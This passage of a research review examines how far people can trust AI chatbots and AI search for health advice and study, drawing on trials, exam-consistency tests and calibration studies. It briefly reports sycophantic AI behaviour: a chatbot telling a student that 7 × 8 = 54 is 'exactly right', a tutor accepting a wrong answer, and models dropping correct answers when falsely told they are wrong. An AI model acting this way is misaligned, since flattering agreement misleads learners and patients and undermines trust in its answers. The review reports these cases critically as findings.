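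Putting the important passages in bold had no significant effect on trust in either experiment and didn't help dependent people notice errors. This is a weaker test than the orange highlights in Li and Aral's experiment, because the bold type only drew attention to important passages, while the highlights marked statements that had conflicting evidence.

### Possible harm and actual benefit

None of these four studies of readers followed people with a health problem of their own. The studies measured ratings, trust and what people said they or someone else should do. A person who says in a survey that they would follow a chatbot's advice about chest pain might still call a doctor when the pain is real, and the reverse is also possible.

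Tests of the answers themselves have the same gap. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, cite the NOHARM study, which compared models' answers on 100 clinical cases with the judgements of 29 physicians. The share of answers with the potential for severe harm ranged from 8.9% for GPT-5.5 to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5.5 is newer than any model in the calibration studies, so the risk persists in newer models. But the figures count answers that could hurt a patient who acted on them, not patients who came to harm. They also don't show how the same patients would have fared with an ordinary search or no advice.

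Menczer explains that documented harm from AI guidance is hard to find because no record exists outside the company's platform, users have no channel for reporting harm, and independent researchers can't measure the consequences. A lack of recorded cases is therefore weak evidence that the answers are safe.

The benefits are real, though they are also poorly measured. Most answers in the radiology study were accurate, including nearly all of those that explained medical terms. Such explanations can help the many patients who now receive their scan reports online before anyone has explained them. Xu and colleagues found that cited pages supported the claims in AI Overviews more often on health than on any other subject they studied.

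Some people may also have no better source they are willing to use. In the experiment by Landrum and colleagues, participants who were more sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less competent. Earlier research links such scepticism to delaying and avoiding visits to the doctor. A good AI answer could be the only sound advice these people accept, and a doctor would be less likely to have the chance to correct a falsely reassuring one.

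## Effects on students

A student who accepts a wrong answer may remember it and build on it. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined a language model's feedback on statistics exams and found eight comments that confused ordinal variables with nominal ones. Ordinal variables have ordered categories, such as poor, fair and good, while nominal variables, such as blood group, have categories with no order. A student who thinks ratings have no order will not understand why anyone would calculate a median rating, and may later choose the wrong statistical tests.

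The paper separates obvious mistakes, which mainly waste students' time, from convincing but wrong explanations that "'silently' introduce incorrect concepts into the students' minds". Beginners struggle to catch a wrong explanation because they would need to understand the concept already. A chatbot can also confirm a student's own mistake. *EduWild* (2026), which classifies the failures of chatbots that teachers set up, gives the example of a student who writes that 7 × 8 = 54 and gets the reply "Exactly right, well done."

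### Consistency and confidence on exam questions

Researchers have mostly tested AI systems as study aids by giving them old exam papers. In *Evaluation of GPT-based large language generative AI models as study aids*, Nagamori, Kosai and colleagues (2025) used Japan's 2023 exam for registered dietitians to test products from 2024. These were ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 and three modes of Bing's chatbot, an early AI search product, with GPT-4. The results are dated, but they show how a system can pass an exam even when its answers are unstable.

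Bing's most accurate mode, Precise, averaged 66.2%, above the 60% pass mark. But of the 30 questions the researchers checked for consistency, it answered only about 10%, or three, correctly in all ten attempts. On average, its answers to a question varied about as much as if it had chosen one option seven times and another three times. A student who practised with it twice could have seen it pass both times but get different questions wrong.

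For *Evaluating AI performance in infectious disease education*, Alzarea, Ishaqui and colleagues (2025) asked five AI systems 160 textbook questions in February and March 2025, then repeated them 24 hours later. They describe Copilot as the most stable because it got 97 right both times. But its correct answers rose from three to seven out of eight on sore throats and fell from six to three out of ten on a spinal infection. Adding up the sizes of these changes across all 20 cases gives the minimum number of questions on which each system must have switched between right and wrong.

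| System | Right at first | Right a day later | Switched, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot (GPT-4 Turbo) | 97 | 97 | 26 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 105 | 93 | 16 |
| Meta AI (Llama) | 96 | 97 | 15 |
| Gemini (1.5 Pro) | 94 | 93 | 13 |
| Perplexity | 101 | 100 | 11 |

The true numbers could be higher, because a gain and a loss within the same case cancel out. The systems' real order is therefore unknown, and Copilot's identical totals do not show that its answers were stable. Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity had access to current web data, so this is one of the few exam studies relevant to AI search.

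Stated confidence would have done little to help students find the errors. Xu, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure*, tested four systems in March 2025 on 237 questions and asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. Depending on the system, 88% to 94% of the wrong answers were rated 8 or higher, as were at least 97% of the right answers.

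GPT-4o expressed lower confidence on only five questions, and got four of them wrong. Low confidence was therefore a good warning, but it accompanied just four of GPT-4o's 71 errors. Its high-confidence answers were wrong 29% of the time, compared with 30% for all its answers. DeepSeek V3's confidence did not differ significantly between its right and wrong answers. This is a sign that its confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right, although the researchers suggest the result means the model misjudged its confidence less.

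Newer models give steadier answers. *Performance of deepseek-R1 and ChatGPT-5.4 thinking* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 3,879 questions from a Chinese exam for medical laboratory staff, in three sessions at least a day apart. In the first session, GPT-5.4 Thinking got 89% right and DeepSeek-R1 got 92%. Agreement between sessions was high, with kappa values from 0.72 to 0.84.

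Most of the errors were stable too. GPT-5.4 got 440 questions wrong in the first session and 328 of those wrong in all three. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 220 out of 313. Both models may have memorised some answers, because the old exam papers are widely available. The models also ran without web search, so the results may not apply to AI search systems, whose sources can change between runs.

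### Whether learners catch planted errors

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) studied how wrong answers affect learners. They built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants could consult an online textbook and search engines. Each answer had a button for reporting problems, and using it could earn them a small bonus.

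According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those who didn't. Some participants may have noticed an error without reporting it, but the low scores suggest that most didn't notice.

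The errors lowered scores more among women and people who knew less about statistics beforehand. Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. Some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which fails when someone knows little or is already mistaken. Tiffany Li, who led the study, suggests that teachers might introduce such chatbots after students have learned the basics.

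In a 2025 mathematics experiment reported in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues gave 252 learners either no feedback or feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong. Learners whose feedback was always wrong still improved significantly, and by more than those without feedback. They also spent more time on the problems and reported more confusion. The researchers think these learners noticed the mistakes and thought harder as a result. Learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback.

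The two results are compatible. Learners can often check a mathematical step by working through it, and feedback that is wrong every time soon makes them suspicious. Learners whose feedback was wrong half the time showed no significant gain. AI search errors are usually scattered among right answers, so students are unlikely to see such an obvious pattern. The mathematics test also used the same questions before and after the feedback, so the gains may not carry over to new problems.

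Even students who notice a mistake may not take it seriously. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) reports that computer science students usually explained away or played down their AI tutors' mistakes. In one case, a student wrote that a program removed everything except text from a list, when it removed the text, and the AI tutor accepted the answer. The student spotted the mistake after seeing the model answers and called it "expected".

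A later experiment, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), tested a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Learners may stop using a chatbot that hedges every answer. Shorter answers helped people detect faulty logic but did not lead them to consult other sources more often.

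These experiments used chatbots, tutors or prepared feedback. None tested an AI search system, whose links might help students catch errors or might only reassure them. To find out, researchers would have to plant errors in AI search answers, leave the links in place, and test students again weeks later.

### Learning from summaries and from links

Students can also learn less from AI answers that are entirely correct. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. Participants learned about a topic from either a language model's summary or ordinary web links, then wrote advice on it.

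Participants who had read summaries reported shallower knowledge, even when the core facts were the same. Their advice was sparser and less original, and recipients were less likely to adopt it. Melumad and Yun argue that people learn partly by finding and combining sources, and that a summary removes that work.

One of the experiments closely resembled AI search because the model supplied live web links alongside its summaries. In Gizmodo, Melumad writes that people who received a summary weren't motivated to look further, and that their knowledge remained shallower than that of ordinary search users. Melumad still considers AI suitable for quick factual questions.

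How deeply students learn something is separate from whether their confidence in it is misplaced. Suppose one student reads in an AI answer that ibuprofen can strain the kidneys of people who take lisinopril. Another learns the same fact from several medical pages, along with the reason and which patients are most at risk. Both students are right and can justifiably be sure of the fact, so better calibration would not deepen the first student's knowledge. A student who studies several bad pages can also develop a detailed but wrong understanding.

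Using AI and ordinary search together may work better than using either alone. Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, randomly assigned 96 students to use GPT-5.3, Bing's ordinary results, or both in separate browser tabs. The students worked on a problem about returns policies for online shops, then on a new but similar problem. Those with GPT-5.3 alone finished fastest and trusted their tool most, but checked least. Students with both tools scored highest on the new problem, and 25 of the 32 tried to check a claim against a second source.

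This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that students will check AI answers unprompted, because the researchers told every group to verify information and the group with GPT-5.3 alone couldn't open web pages. Students also kept their tools for the second problem, so the scores measure how well they worked with help rather than what they had learned.

### Gains from AI tutoring

Some trials show that AI can improve learning. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a randomised trial in British classrooms where human tutors supervised LearnLM, a Google model designed for teaching. The tutors approved 74.4% of its messages without changes. Students taught this way did about as well on immediate tests as those with human tutors alone, and did better when they moved on to a new topic. Because tutors reviewed the messages, the trial doesn't show what would happen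 if students received them unchecked.

*The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, a meta-analysis from May 2026, combined 12 trials of personalised learning aids built on language models. The 955 students gained about half a standard deviation in knowledge on average. The results varied so much that another trial could plausibly find a large gain or a substantial loss, and the researchers rated the certainty of the evidence very low.

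How a tutor responds to errors also matters. *Turning Errors into Successes*, an experiment from November 2026, compared an AI tutor that asked guiding questions with versions that only gave explanations. The questioning tutor led students to the right answer after 131 of their 206 errors. Its students scored nine percentage points higher on a later test of the practised material, a barely statistically significant difference, and had no advantage on other material.

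Such gains may not carry over to AI search, because an AI search system normally supplies the answer that a questioning tutor makes students work out. Students can also feel engaged without learning more. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* cites a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported greater engagement but scored lower on tests than those who used traditional study methods.

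### Comparing repeated answers

One suggestion is that students ask a question several times and compare the answers. Suppose a student asks whether a rating of poor, fair or good is nominal or ordinal, and the system wrongly answers "nominal". The student asks twice more, each time in a new conversation.

If the system answers "nominal" in 40% of runs, the chance that at least one of the two new answers is "ordinal", the correct answer, is 1 − 0.4², or 84%, so comparing the answers will probably expose the error. If the system answers "nominal" in 95% of runs, perhaps because the same bad page always ranks first in the results, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. The student will probably get three matching wrong answers and become more confident in the mistake.

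On the nursing exam, GPT-4o, an older model, got 76 questions wrong on its first attempt. It chose a different option for 52 of them on its second attempt, so comparing the two answers would have exposed about two-thirds of the errors. It also changed 19 answers that had been right. The second prompt asked the model to explain every option before choosing, so the test was not an exact repeat.

Repeating questions would have helped less with GPT-5.4, whose answers were more consistent. Of its 440 errors in the first session of the laboratory exam, 112 were on questions it got right in at least one of the other two sessions. Comparing answers across all three sessions would have exposed those 112 errors, and more if the model chose different wrong options on the remaining 328 questions. If it chose the same wrong option each time on those 328, 9% of the answers that matched across all three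 sessions were wrong, compared with 11% of its answers in the first session alone.

Taking the most common of several AI answers reduces errors more in some subjects than in others. KQED, a public broadcaster, describes a 2024 study by Pardos and Bhandari in which ChatGPT answered each mathematics problem ten times. Choosing the most common answer cut errors in basic algebra from 25% to zero, but errors in statistics only from 29% to 13%.

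Challenging an answer in the same conversation is a poor substitute for asking again in a new one. In the nursing study, Xu, Cong and colleagues told each model three times that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. Gemini 2.0 Pro changed 43 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 10 errors, so its score fell from 205 to 172.

Asking a different system may be more useful than repeating the question. On the laboratory exam, DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered 239 of the 440 questions that GPT-5.4 got wrong in the first session. Comparing the two models would have exposed more than half of GPT-5.4's errors, although a student would still have needed a textbook to tell which model was right. Both models were wrong on the other 201 questions. Two AI search systems could share even more errors if they relied on the same bad page.
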